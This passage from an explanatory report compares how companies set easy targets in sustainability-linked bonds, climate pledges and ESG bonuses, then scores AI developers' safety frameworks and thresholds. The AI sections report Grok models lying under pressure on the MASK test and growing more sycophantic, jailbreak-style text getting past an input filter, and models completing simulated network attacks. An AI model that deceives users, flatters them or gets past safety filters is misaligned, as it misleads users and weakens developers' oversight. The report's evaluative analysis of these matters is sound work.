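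Selection could also affect the results, because companies choose whether to issue these bonds. Issuers were larger and more indebted than other companies, and were much more likely to have sold green bonds before. Berrada and colleagues addressed this partly by comparing each company with its own past. They also found no significant difference in trend between issuers and other companies before the sale, and the faster decline began only the year after. Issuers are therefore unlikely to have simply been companies that were already improving faster.

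Some companies may still have planned to speed up before they sold the bond. A company that has just approved new wind farms or the closure of a coal plant can confidently promise lower emissions, and its emissions will fall faster after the sale even if the bond has no effect. General Mills, for example, had signed wind agreements before it sold its bond. The small penalties make this explanation more plausible, since avoiding a step-up that adds half a percent to a company's interest bill is unlikely to cover the cost of doubling its rate of progress. Concern for reputation could also explain the change, in which case the bond would be partly responsible.

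Feldhütter and colleagues' model predicts that about 14% of issuers will miss their targets if they double their pace, and 39% if the bonds change nothing. Results from the 250 bonds tested in 2025 could help distinguish these possibilities, provided that analysts count companies as well as bonds and allow for industry-wide shocks.

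## Corporate climate goals and executive bonuses

Most corporate climate goals have no bond or loan attached. A company announces a percentage cut in emissions and a date, and no contract requires it to pay a penalty or report the result if it falls short. Thousands of companies have set such goals and many of the end dates have passed, so the samples are much larger than in the bond market. Executive bonuses also allow a comparison between environmental and financial targets, because the same company often pays its managers for meeting both.

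### Climate targets that ended in 2020

*Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) tracked 1,041 companies whose emissions targets ended in 2020. The data came from CDP, formerly the Carbon Disclosure Project, which sends companies a yearly climate questionnaire. To be included, a target had to cover at least 80% of the company's Scope 1 or Scope 2 emissions and end more than three years after its base year. The average target was a cut of about 24%. Together, the companies directly emitted 2.5 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases in 2020, about 5% of the world total.

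Jiang and colleagues counted a target as met if the company reported reaching it. They counted it as failed if the company was still reporting on it in 2021 but had fallen short, and as disappeared if the company stopped mentioning it before 2021 without having reached it.

| Outcome | Companies | Share | Estimated share had every target been tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met | 633 | 60.8% | 72% |
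| Failed | 88 | 8.5% | 28% |
| Disappeared | 320 | 30.7% | |

The last column is a rough estimate. Some of the disappeared targets were absolute, meaning they limited tonnes of emissions rather than emissions per unit of output or sales. For these, Jiang and colleagues could compare the company's 2020 emissions with the abandoned target, and found that 63% of the companies would have missed it. If the same share applied to all 320 companies, about 202 would have missed their targets, more than twice as many as the 88 that reported a failure.

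Disappeared targets therefore matter more than failed ones. The estimate of 28% suggests that the targets were harder than the reported failure rate of 12% would imply, and that many companies avoided being measured against a target by dropping it. A low failure rate can result from easy targets or from the freedom to abandon them, and reported results can't distinguish between these causes.

Jiang and colleagues found that the companies whose targets disappeared probably include some that replaced a 2020 goal with a more ambitious one for a later year. Companies with disappeared targets cut emissions about as fast as those that met theirs, although they had more often been behind schedule in earlier years. The pandemic explains few of the disappearances, since only 15% of these companies stopped reporting in 2020.

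The count may also be too low. A company that met one target and dropped another is classed as having met its target, and the sample excludes companies that stopped answering CDP. The failure count can be very misleading. In the energy industry, only two companies reported a failure, but about 39% had targets that disappeared.

Targets also disappeared more often in countries with compulsory environmental disclosure or a carbon price. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies under more pressure may find it less damaging to drop a target quietly than to miss it. Alternatively, companies elsewhere may face less scrutiny when they report success. Many bond contracts, by contrast, penalise a company that fails to report its result.

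### Credit for announcing, little penalty for missing

Companies publicised their successes more than their failures. Twelve issued press releases about meeting a 2020 target, and none issued one about missing a 2020 target. Jiang and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 companies that missed their targets. Only 26 acknowledged the failure, and just 16 did so in plain words such as "missed". The news media covered three of the 88 failures and none of the targets that disappeared.

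Investors and rating agencies hardly reacted either. Share prices did not move significantly in the three days around the release of the results. Companies that missed their targets did not receive significantly more environmental proposals from shareholders, worse media coverage or lower environmental ratings than companies that met them. The one exception was that the rating agency MSCI gave lower scores to companies that had missed unambitious targets. With only 88 failures in the sample, a small penalty could have gone undetected, but a large one is unlikely.

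Announcing the targets, on the other hand, had brought companies better environmental ratings and more favourable media coverage, though no significant rise in share prices. A company could therefore gain from setting a target and lose little by missing it, whether the target was hard or easy. Weak accountability should make an announced target poor evidence of what the company intends to do, but it wouldn't by itself lead companies to choose easy targets.

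Publicity may make missing a target more damaging. Newspaper headlines reported that the food company Kraft Heinz and the delivery company FedEx had missed their targets. From the day before the article to ten days after it, Kraft Heinz's shares fell by 5.8% and FedEx's by 4.2%, relative to the returns predicted from market movements. Both companies received environmental proposals from shareholders the following year. Two cases can't establish that the articles caused the falls, but they fit the idea that a miss hurts a company only when people hear about it. Both companies had also admitted the failure in their own reports, so any penalty fell on companies that were among the most candid.

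These results weaken the argument that concern for their reputation makes companies meet ordinary climate goals. Defenders of sustainability-linked bonds usually make the same argument when critics say the penalties are small. The results weaken it less for bonds, because an issuer that misses its target has to tell its investors and pay them.

### What the survey data leave out

CDP's figures cover only companies that CDP chose to survey, that answered and that agreed to publication. Aldy and colleagues avoided this problem by building a database from the public reports of 2,986 companies in the Russell 3000, an index that covers most of the US stock market by value. In 2023, more than 1,000 of these companies had an emissions target recorded in CDP's data, the new database or both. Of those, 39% appeared in both, 3% only in CDP's data and 58% only in the new database, so a study that relied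 on CDP would have missed more than half of the companies with targets.

The gap was much smaller in the early 2010s, when CDP identified more companies with targets than the search of public reports did. Since many of the targets due in 2020 were set in the 2010s, Jiang and colleagues' sample is probably more complete than the 2023 comparison implies. But the companies in their sample were worth more and had better environmental records than others that responded to CDP, so the results may make companies in general look better than they are.

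Newspapers are an even poorer source. Aldy and colleagues used a language model to search the Wall Street Journal, the New York Times and Barron's from 2005 to 2023. They found climate or environmental articles about 374 of the companies, but the model identified emissions targets for only 27. Another 301 of these companies had targets in their own publications. The model may have missed some mentions, but the difference is large enough to suggest why so few failures became news.

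Outsiders may also have to work out for themselves that a company has missed its target. The US electricity company Xcel Energy promised to cut its emissions per unit by 7% between 2003 and 2012, and later to cut total emissions by 23% between 2005 and 2017. Aldy and colleagues calculated from power plant data that it missed both targets. In 2018 it promised a cut of 80% by 2030. This harder target doesn't fit the simple explanation that companies choose easy ones, though its later date also means a longer wait to find out whether Xcel met it.

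Companies weaken their targets more often than they strengthen them, but the type of target they set has improved. In 2010, roughly half of the targets in the database measured emissions relative to output or another quantity that can grow, so a company could meet them merely by growing faster than its emissions. By 2024, more than three-quarters limited total emissions.

### Emissions after a net-zero pledge

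A net-zero pledge commits a company to cut its emissions as far as possible and to remove as much greenhouse gas from the atmosphere as it still emits, usually by 2050. *Corporate net zero targets* (Dietz and Hastreiter, 2026) counted such pledges or close equivalents among 1,972 large companies, mostly in high-emission industries. The number rose from 70 in 2019 to 1,236 in 2024.

Nobody can yet say whether companies will meet these pledges, so Dietz and Hastreiter tested whether emissions changed in the first few years. They matched companies that had pledged with companies that had not yet pledged but were similar in size, emissions, climate management, region and industry, then compared how emissions changed in the two groups. The matched sample contained 906 companies.

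Emissions mostly fell faster after a pledge, especially two to three years later, but the differences were too uncertain to rule out no effect. In a smaller sample of about 200 major emitters, emissions per unit of physical output appeared to fall more. That sample was too small to match companies that pledged with similar ones that didn't, so other differences between the two groups may have affected the result.

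Before the pledge, emissions in the two matched groups followed similar paths, which suggests that companies weren't simply announcing a decline already under way. But among the companies that pledged, demanding planning practices, such as testing the business against climate scenarios or setting an internal carbon price, became more common in the year before the pledge and continued to spread afterwards. The early change came mainly from companies that pledged in 2021. For them, the pledge seems to have been one step in a shift that had already started.

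Dietz and Hastreiter consider three theories of what a pledge does. The first is that the pledge is symbolic, and the second is that the company intends to act but is waiting for cheaper technology and clearer government policy. Both predict little early change. The third predicts early emissions cuts, because a difficult goal focuses managers' attention and effort. The results don't fully fit any of the three. The lack of large early cuts is evidence against a strong version of the third theory, but the changes in planning suggest that the pledges aren't purely symbolic. If companies are waiting, the delay adds to warming even if they reach zero on time, because warming depends on total emissions over the whole period.

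A distant net-zero date makes it easy for today's managers to promise something they will never have to deliver. Many companies have reduced this problem by adding earlier goals. In Aldy and colleagues' database, more than 85% of companies with long-term net-zero targets also had nearer-term targets.

Earlier research was somewhat more favourable to voluntary commitments. *Firm Commitments* (Bolton and Kacperczyk, 2021) found that companies committing through CDP or the Science Based Targets initiative went on to reduce their emissions further. But these companies chose to take part, and Dietz and Hastreiter note that more recent studies of the initiative found strong self-selection and limited average effects in the short term.

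### Harder targets and older base years

A high success rate would be a sign of easy targets if companies missed hard targets more often than easy ones, but the evidence that they do is weak. *The Effect of Target Difficulty on Target Completion* (Ioannou, Li and Serafeim, 2016) used CDP data and found that companies with more difficult carbon targets completed a higher percentage of them. Jiang and colleagues found no link between how ambitious a target was and whether it failed.

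One possible explanation is that difficult goals lead people to try harder, a standard finding in psychology. Ioannou and colleagues found that the effect was stronger in high-pollution industries and for projects that required new knowledge, which fits this explanation if hard goals help most where the solution isn't obvious. The effect was weaker when companies paid managers for meeting the targets. Similarly, the laboratory workers set lower goals when a bonus depended on reaching them, although they chose their own goals and the managers may not have.

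Selection could produce the same pattern without any extra effort by companies. A company that has already signed wind contracts can confidently announce a large emissions cut, while one without such contracts announces a small cut and struggles to achieve it. The percentage cut then measures the company's opportunities more than the difficulty of the target.

An old base year also lets a company count cuts it made before announcing its target. Tesco had nearly reached its 60% target this way, with six years of earlier reductions. A study that measures difficulty by the size of the cut would classify a target like Tesco's as both very hard and nearly complete. Research that ranks targets by their advertised percentages needs to subtract the progress made before the announcement.

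There is little direct evidence on how companies choose base years. Jiang and colleagues measured a target's length from its base year, not from its announcement, so their success rate may include cuts that companies made before announcing the target. Aldy and colleagues have not tested their idea that companies favour high baselines. Their database should make a test possible, because it records base years and announcement dates where companies disclose them.

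The clearest examples of high baselines so far come from governments. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, formerly communist countries could measure their cuts from a base year before the Berlin Wall fell. The United States adopted 2005 as its base year before the 2009 Copenhagen climate talks, and many developing countries have measured their Paris goals against forecasts for 2030. Aldy and colleagues call such high baselines "quite common" in national targets. Governments and companies face different pressures, so these examples show only that choosing a high baseline is a familiar method.

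### Environmental and social targets in executive bonuses

Large companies commonly pay executives an annual bonus that rises or falls with results on several weighted targets. Many bonuses now include environmental, social and governance (ESG) targets, such as fewer workplace injuries, lower emissions or a more diverse workforce. A committee of independent directors formally sets the targets, but it relies on the executives for much of what it knows about the company.

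Badawi and Bartlett (2024), in *ESG Overperformance*, read the 2023 pay disclosures of S&P 500 companies. They found ESG targets at 315 companies, 304 of which used them in the annual bonus. They could determine the results for the ESG targets at 247 companies and compared them with the results for financial targets.

| Result in the annual bonus | ESG targets | Financial targets |
|---|---|---|
| Met or exceeded every target | 76% | 44% |
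| Met some and missed others | 22% | 34% |
| Missed every target | 2% | 22% |

The number of targets at each company can't easily explain this gap. A company with more targets is less likely to miss all of them but also less likely to meet all of them, whereas ESG targets did better on both measures.

Albuquerque (2025), in a conference discussion of *ESG Overperformance*, raised a more serious concern, that companies may disclose successes more readily than failures. The results were unclear at 57 of the 304 companies. Even if all 57 had missed at least one ESG target, 62% of the 304 would have met every ESG target, still well above the 44% for financial targets. The difference in the share of companies that missed every target is less robust. If all 57 had missed every ESG target, that share would be 21%, almost the same as for financial targets, though this is unlikely.

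ESG targets made up about 15% of the bonus on average, and Badawi and Bartlett (2025) put them at about 3% of the chief executive's potential pay. Bonuses for easy targets would therefore add little to most executives' income, so companies more plausibly set such targets for the sake of appearance than out of greed. A company that publicly misses a safety or diversity goal may look as if it doesn't care, and Badawi and Bartlett suggest that companies avoid this embarrassment by choosing targets they expect to meet.

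### Easy goals, real effort or lenient scoring

Lenient scoring is easiest to see when a target has no number. In its 2022 fiscal year, Microsoft based 10% of chief executive Satya Nadella's $7.5 million target bonus on culture, diversity and sustainability. This portion had no numerical target, so outsiders couldn't have known beforehand what would count as failure. The board decided that Nadella had greatly exceeded expectations and paid 165% of that portion, about $1.24 million. The following year it paid 110%, citing among other things layoffs carried out with "a focus on dignity and respect for the impacted employees".

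Other evidence supports this explanation. Badawi and Bartlett found that executives missed numerical targets more often than discretionary ones. Of the 59 companies that missed at least one ESG target, more than a third missed a worker safety measure, typically the injury rate that US companies report to the government. *ESG metrics and executive pay* (2025), by the pay consultancy WTW, also found that annual bonus payouts tended to be higher for targets judged by opinion than for numerical ones. In WTW's analysis, payouts for ESG and financial targets were about the same, except in North American annual bonuses, where ESG payouts were notably higher. Badawi and Bartlett's sample comes from North American annual bonuses, so the gap they found may not apply to bonuses elsewhere or to long-term pay.

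Albuquerque offers a more innocent explanation, which is that executives may have greater control over ESG goals than over profits, which depend on customers, competitors and the wider economy. A manager can make sure every employee completes a training course but can't guarantee sales in a recession. Executives could therefore miss ESG targets less often even if those targets demanded as much work as profit targets. The injury results fit this account too, because accidents depend partly on luck.

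If extra effort explained the high success rate, companies that met their ESG targets should have improved more than others. Badawi and Bartlett found no significant link between meeting the targets and ESG ratings from three agencies. This is weak evidence against the effort explanation, because ratings are a poor measure of results. For example, Jiang and colleagues found that environmental ratings rose when companies announced climate targets but hardly moved when companies missed them.

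Physical outcomes are a better test of whether companies met their targets through effort or because the targets were easy. *Determinants and Consequences of ESG Target Difficulty in CEO Compensation Contracts* used US pay disclosures from 2006 to 2020 and found that companies more likely to meet their ESG targets had worse records on workplace injuries and air pollution. Their records should have been better if effort explained their success, so this is the best evidence that many of the goals were easy. But it is only a correlation, and companies in dangerous industries might choose cautious targets because their results are harder to control. Socially responsible investors were still more likely to invest in companies that met their targets, which rewards boards for setting easy ones.

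Companies can also make a bonus easy to earn through their choice of metric. Gantchev, Giannetti and Hober (2026), in *Beyond ESG*, examined executive contracts around the world and found that companies often added ESG metrics in areas where they were already strong. The metrics had a negligible effect on overall ESG results. Companies tended to add them after many shareholders had voted against executive pay, and often chose metrics that the firms advising shareholders preferred. They seem to have done so more to win approval for the pay plan than to change what managers did.

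That finding complicates one of Badawi and Bartlett's arguments. They found that companies that met all their ESG targets faced more opposition in shareholder votes on pay, and took this as a sign of weak oversight. But shareholder discontent may have come first and led companies to add easy metrics. Albuquerque points out that shareholders may also have been objecting to another part of the pay package. Badawi and Bartlett found no meaningful link between meeting all ESG targets and standard measures of weak governance or chief executive power.

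Bonuses can still lead to real improvements. Cohen, Kadach and colleagues (2023), in *Executive Compensation Tied to ESG Performance*, found that emissions fell at companies that adopted ESG pay. According to IESE's *ESG-linked executive pay*, a business school summary, the study covered nearly 4,400 companies in 21 countries, and such pay works only if companies design it carefully. *CEO Compensation*, a paper on environmental bonuses and Scope 1 emissions, found only small and statistically insignificant effects. It attributes this to the environmental part of the bonus, which is usually minor and mostly relies on criteria nobody can verify.

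The type of target may partly explain this disagreement. *Implicit versus explicit contracting in executive compensation* (2026) distinguishes explicit targets, which state a measure in advance, from implicit ones, which leave the result to the board's discretion. Altiorem's summary of the research reports that emissions intensity was 41% lower with explicit emissions targets, while implicit ones had no measurable effect. A few per cent of an executive's pay is unlikely to produce so large a difference on its own, so it probably also reflects which companies are willing to commit to a number. Chief executives earned 2.9% more at companies with environmental or social pay targets, mainly because of implicit targets for things that are hard to measure. Those targets had some benefit, since companies that used them had 8.5% higher ratings for managing talent, but lenient scoring would produce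 the same pay pattern.

Smaller companies provide some evidence against the view that ESG bonuses are mostly for show. Badawi and Bartlett (2025) extended their work to 1,719 companies outside the S&P 500, using a language model to read the disclosures. Only about 24% tied executive pay to ESG targets, and executives at those companies met the targets less often than executives at the largest companies did. Companies in financial distress were more likely to include ESG targets but less likely to pay out on them. A company that wanted only to raise executives' pay or improve its image would have little reason to set targets and then withhold the bonuses.

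## Where AI developers set their danger thresholds

Executives missed numerical bonus targets more often than targets that boards judged subjectively. Most AI developers have written their danger thresholds in words rather than numbers, which leaves similar room for judgement. Researchers have compared these texts by counting what they contain, scoring how specific they are and, most recently, converting their wording into a common unit of harm.

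### Twelve frameworks, scored

Of the twelve frameworks published by December 2025, only those of Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA lacked capability thresholds, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Google DeepMind's framework covered five dangers, including harmful manipulation and models that work against their developers. Meta's covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, so it had no threshold for a model that automates AI research.

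A count includes exact and vague thresholds alike. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the same twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company scored 0% on a criterion it never mentioned, 50% for a moderately detailed commitment and 100% for an exemplary one. Tentative wording such as "we may consider" earned less than "we will". The overall score gave equal weight to four broad areas.

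| Area | Median | Highest company | Best provisions combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting thresholds | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Safeguards and monitoring | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

The last column shows what a company would score if it copied the best of the twelve companies' provisions for each criterion. Cohere scored lowest overall, at 8%.

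Even the best existing provisions were weak in the area that includes thresholds, and they scored lower there than in any other area. No company stated how likely a given level of harm would have to be before it became unacceptable. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for numerical thresholds. A typical threshold referred to "meaningful uplift" without explaining how much help was meaningful. Companies also scored close to zero on finding dangers that nobody had yet identified, and the median score for assurance against a loss of control over AI was 6%.

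### What the scores measure

Stelling and colleagues scored frameworks on whether they described a process, not on the quality of that process. They note that a company could therefore score well with a threshold set too high to catch a dangerous model. Anthropic scored highest overall even though the version of its framework they assessed had no settled threshold for cyberattacks.

Rankings also depend on what evidence the assessors consider. In this study, Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. Another project, AI Lab Watch, also considered evidence beyond the frameworks, such as safety research, and gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. This study's scorers work at the risk management organisation SaferAI and disclose that it helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, which came third with 24%. They published their reasons for all 780 individual scores, so outsiders can check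 for favouritism.

The text of a safety framework is poor evidence of a developer's conduct, because the developer may take unpublished precautions or break its promises. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI had committed to share test results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers report them.

The scores also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy, which it replaced in February 2026. xAI has twice replaced the text that its score is based on.

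### Three companies' cyber thresholds

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the cyber thresholds in OpenAI's framework of April 2025, Google DeepMind's of September 2025 and Anthropic's of February 2026.

| Company and level | What a model must do to cross the threshold |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" | Remove obstacles to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" |
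| OpenAI, "Critical" | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack from a broad goal |
| Google DeepMind | Help enough with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" |
| Anthropic | No threshold |

OpenAI defines its thresholds by what a model can do, while Google DeepMind defines its threshold by the harm that would follow. A model could therefore reach OpenAI's "High" level without crossing Google DeepMind's threshold. Google DeepMind has no equivalent of OpenAI's "Critical" level.

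Anthropic listed sophisticated cyberattacks as a possible serious risk but wrote that the right threshold and safeguards were "not clear at present". It dropped the category in February 2026 without settling the question, although it continued to test its models' hacking abilities. Because its policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, it never obliges the company to add safeguards against them.

### Converting words into expected harm

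To compare such different wordings, Anterola and colleagues estimate how much harm a model would add in an average year. For each type of attack, they calculate

expected harm = N × P × h

N is the number of attempts a year, P the probability that an attempt succeeds and h the harm from each success. They do the calculation with and without the AI model, then add up the differences across all types of attack.

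Suppose criminals attempt 100,000 ransomware attacks a year on small companies, and each success costs the victim $200,000. The table compares attacks made without AI help, with help from one model, and with help from a more capable model. All the figures are invented.

| | Without AI | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 100,000 | 120,000 | 120,000 |
| Chance of success | 5% | 7% | 10% |
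| Harm per success | $200,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Expected harm a year | $1.00 billion | $1.68 billion | $2.40 billion |
| Harm added by the model | | $0.68 billion | $1.40 billion |

If both models can carry out the whole attack on a reasonably well-protected company, both reach OpenAI's "High" level. Whether they cross Google DeepMind's threshold depends on the meaning of "severe". If severe harm starts at $500 million a year, both models cross. At $1 billion only Model B does, and at $10 billion neither does. The formula doesn't determine which figure counts as severe, so Google DeepMind's threshold has no definite position until the company chooses one.

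The calculation also separates a model's abilities from its safeguards. If restricting access to Model B cut the added harm by 90%, the figure would fall to $140 million. The model would still have crossed both thresholds, because both companies judge capability before counting safeguards, but the safeguards might be adequate.

Anterola and colleagues apply the method to a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, released in April 2026. Starting from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, they calculate that unrestricted public access to such a model would add $67.9 billion. To keep the increase below $1 billion, safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access (1 ÷ 67.9).

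The method's parameter values are illustrative, and the result is very sensitive to them. Raising only the estimate of current cybercrime harm from $100 billion to $1 trillion increases the added harm from about $14 billion to $136 billion and cuts the permitted exposure from 7.4% to 0.7%. The method is therefore more useful for showing what a company would have to measure than for deciding whether a particular release is safe.

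About 73% of the $67.9 billion comes from common crimes such as phishing, in which fraudsters trick people into revealing passwords. The other $18 billion comes from more sophisticated attacks. Google DeepMind's threshold concerns high-impact attacks, so much of the total arguably doesn't count towards it. The $1 billion benchmark comes from California's AI safety law, which applies it to the damage from a single incident, but the calculation adds up many separate crimes over a year.

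### A common minimum threshold

Anterola and colleagues also propose a simpler cyber threshold that doesn't depend on these dollar figures. A developer would have to strengthen its safeguards once a model could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network within a fixed computing budget. No model did this before 2026. That April, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in six of ten.

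To avoid relying on one lucky run, they require the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. But with the interval they chose, a single success meets this requirement. One completion in ten attempts, for example, gives a lower limit of about 0.25%. Their rule therefore counts any success, which is defensible because one success proves that the model can do the task.

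This threshold is strict compared with other AI thresholds, since two models had already crossed it when the paper appeared. The paper's threshold for automated AI research is much looser. It applies when a model speeds up AI progress to at least five times the trend for at least three months, by which time the field would have made 15 months of normal progress in three. The threshold is this loose because the paper's method was to find a level that all three companies' texts already accept, which yields the least demanding one.

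For biological weapons, they could not set a threshold. All three companies word their lower level similarly, describing help for people with limited expertise or resources. But no existing test is hard enough for current models, accepted across the industry and broad enough to cover every stage from planning an attack to carrying it out. Sophisticated biological attacks are also so rare that researchers have almost no past cases to check their estimates against.

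### xAI's limit on dishonesty

A test score leaves less room for interpretation than a phrase such as "severe scale". In the framework it published on 20 August, xAI (2025) set two numerical conditions for releasing a model. The model had to be dishonest on fewer than half of the questions in a test called MASK and answer fewer than 1 in 20 requests for restricted knowledge about biology and chemistry.

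MASK contains 1,000 questions. Testers put the model in a situation that gives it a reason to lie, then ask separately what it believes. The dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which the model holds a consistent belief but contradicts it under pressure. A rate of 50% therefore doesn't mean that half of a model's everyday answers are lies.

xAI's limit on dishonesty works like a bond target, because xAI wants its models to stay within it, and Grok 4 already did. The *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), dated the same day as the framework, reports a dishonesty rate of 43%, which had already been lowered by an instruction telling the model to be honest.

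Not all later models stayed below 50%. The table adds results from xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) and *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), and from Microsoft's product page *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*.

| Model | Dishonesty rate |
|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 43% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 72% |
| Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | 47% |
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | 63% |
| Grok 4.1, with reasoning | 49% |
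| Grok 4.1, without reasoning | 46% |
| Grok 4.20, on a modified test | 27% |

Two of the six later results exceed the limit. Grok 4.1's 49% is too close to the limit to tell whether the model truly meets it, since chance variation on a 1,000-question test is about three percentage points either way. xAI's main model easily met the limit when the company set it, but not every later model did.

Six days after xAI published the limit, its coding model Grok Code Fast 1 exceeded it. xAI wrote that the result did not raise serious concerns, because it didn't expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. It added that the model was less capable than Grok 4 in every dangerous area it tested. On a virology test, for example, the coding model scored 29%, compared with 60% for Grok 4.

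xAI's limit made no exception for coding models, which can do damage that a chatbot can't because they edit files and run code. Still, a less capable model may well be less dangerous even if it lies more. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that xAI never directly acknowledged breaking its own rule. The company seems to have based its decision on a broader judgement of risk than the published number.

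The limit on restricted requests was stricter, but the filter's miss rate depended on how testers worded the requests. Grok 4.1's input filter missed 3% of direct biology requests and none of the chemistry ones, both within the 5% limit. When testers added text designed to trick the filter, it missed 20% of biology requests and 12% of chemistry requests. The model may still refuse requests that get past the filter, so these figures don't prove a breach of the limit, but they show that a numerical limit also has to specify the test conditions.

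Stelling and colleagues wrote that no company had set a measurable standard for its safeguards, but the limit of 1 in 20 looks like one. METR counted xAI among the companies with capability thresholds, although both of xAI's numerical limits concerned a model's behaviour rather than its capabilities. xAI also tested virology skills and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, but set no limit for either. Grok 4 scored far above the human experts' 22% on virology, and the sycophancy rate rose from 7% for Grok 4 to about 20% for Grok 4.1.

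xAI (2025) kept both limits when it updated the framework in December. The version that xAI (2026) adopted on 30 June contains neither, and no other numerical threshold. It covers more types of risk and promises a full assessment at least once a year, but the company now decides whether a risk is acceptable by "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". The test itself remains in use. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* and xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) both include a version of MASK, but outsiders no longer have a published limit with which to compare the results.

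### Magic's benchmarks

Magic, a company that develops coding models, also relies heavily on benchmark scores, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Its policy covers cyberattacks, automated AI research, models that copy themselves and possibly biological weapons. But Magic calls the danger levels for these risks "illustrative" and has promised to develop detailed tests before releasing its most advanced coding models. A company can therefore measure general ability precisely but describe the danger only loosely.

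A test score is also less informative if the developer didn't try to draw out the model's full abilities. Seven of the twelve companies stated that they would try to do so. xAI and Magic, the two that rely most on benchmarks, were not among the seven.

### How easy the thresholds were

The tests of an easy target give different answers for different companies.

| Threshold | Position relative to the company's models | Consequence of crossing or breach | Room to redefine it |
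|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" for cyber | A model reached it about a year later | Safeguards before release | Meaning of "reasonably hardened" |
| Google DeepMind, cyber | Unclear without a number | Safeguards, mostly described as options | Meaning of "severe scale" |
| Anthropic, cyber | No threshold | None under the policy | Could add one later |
| xAI, dishonesty | Main model already met the limit | xAI released the coding model anyway | Removed in June 2026 |
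| Magic, danger levels | Unclear, because the levels are illustrative | Strong safeguards | Tests left for later |

OpenAI's "High" level is the best evidence that developers set some thresholds within reach. OpenAI published the level in April 2025, treated GPT-5 as High for biological risk that August as a precaution, and classified GPT-5.5 as High for cyber risk in April 2026. The "Critical" level is harder to assess because OpenAI has not published tests that would show when a model reaches it.

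AI capabilities can improve quickly enough for a threshold that looked remote when a company wrote it to apply within a year. In the 32-step network attack, Anterola and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5 completed an average of 11 steps in November 2025 and that GPT-5.5, five months later, completed 22. Setting a remote threshold is therefore weaker evidence of gaming for an AI developer than for a bond issuer, which usually has a steadier trend to extrapolate.

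xAI's limit fits the pattern of an easy target most closely. Its main model met the limit from the start, a breach had no visible consequence, and the company later removed the number. An earlier episode is also suggestive. A draft from February 2025, which xAI (2025) intended only for models not yet in development, contained specific capability thresholds. Stelling and colleagues note that Grok 4 exceeded the draft's cyber thresholds and that the final framework left them out. The sequence is compatible with a company avoiding its own rule, or with one that had lost confidence in the tests.

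### The case for distant and loosely worded thresholds

A threshold that sounds extreme may be appropriate. The Seoul commitments call for companies to identify intolerable risks, and OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Ordinary models should fall well short of that. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for companies to define at least one level of risk that their model has not reached. A high threshold is less of a concern when the framework also includes a lower one, as OpenAI's does, because the developer then has to act before the worst dangers arrive.

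The main argument for describing thresholds in words comes from Microsoft, which prefers qualitative thresholds because they offer "important flexibility" while the understanding of AI risk is still developing, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The failure to find a usable threshold for biological weapons supports this view, as does Cybench, a set of hacking challenges on which the best models now score about 93%, leaving little room to tell them apart. Test results also depend on computing power. In the network test, raising a model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text it processes) improved performance by up to 59%. A company that had used a test score as its threshold in 2024 might have had to replace it by now.

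Cohere left the danger of models copying themselves out of its safety framework because it considered the research immature. That uncertainty could better justify setting a cautious threshold and revising it later than setting none. OpenAI has set a numerical threshold even in a difficult area, AI that improves itself. One of its conditions is a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

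We can't tell from a threshold's wording why a company chose it. But immature science is a weaker explanation for gaps in governance, because companies can borrow governance practices from other industries. Stelling and colleagues found that seven of the twelve companies scored 0% for involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was also 0%. Without such checks, the people who want to release a model may also decide what the threshold means.

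## Dangerous compared with what? Baselines in AI frameworks

Many danger thresholds depend on how much a model helps an attacker, and that depends on what the attacker could do without it. Bonds raise the same problem, since one General Mills target could be a cut of 17%, 21% or 33% depending on the baseline year. AI developers use four main comparison points: people with only the internet, people with existing AI models, a world without generative AI, and a past rate of research progress.

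The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) collects the wording of member companies' thresholds as of May 2025. Amazon's threshold concerned help beyond "other publicly available research or tools", which would include rival models. OpenAI's baseline was the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT, which is close to a world without generative AI. Anthropic's baseline was the online resources available in 2023, when capable chatbots were already public. For cyberattacks, Google DeepMind compares a model's effect with a world "without generative AI", according to Anterola and colleagues. For AI that speeds up AI research, companies use past rates of progress as the baseline.

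### How the control group decides the verdict

In an uplift trial, one group of people attempts a task with the model and a control group attempts it without. The uplift is the first group's average score divided by the second's. The table shows two possible results for the same model. The scores are invented, and so is the rule that an uplift of 1.5 requires stronger safeguards.

| What the control group uses | Control score | Score with the new model | Uplift | Verdict |
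|---|---|---|---|---|
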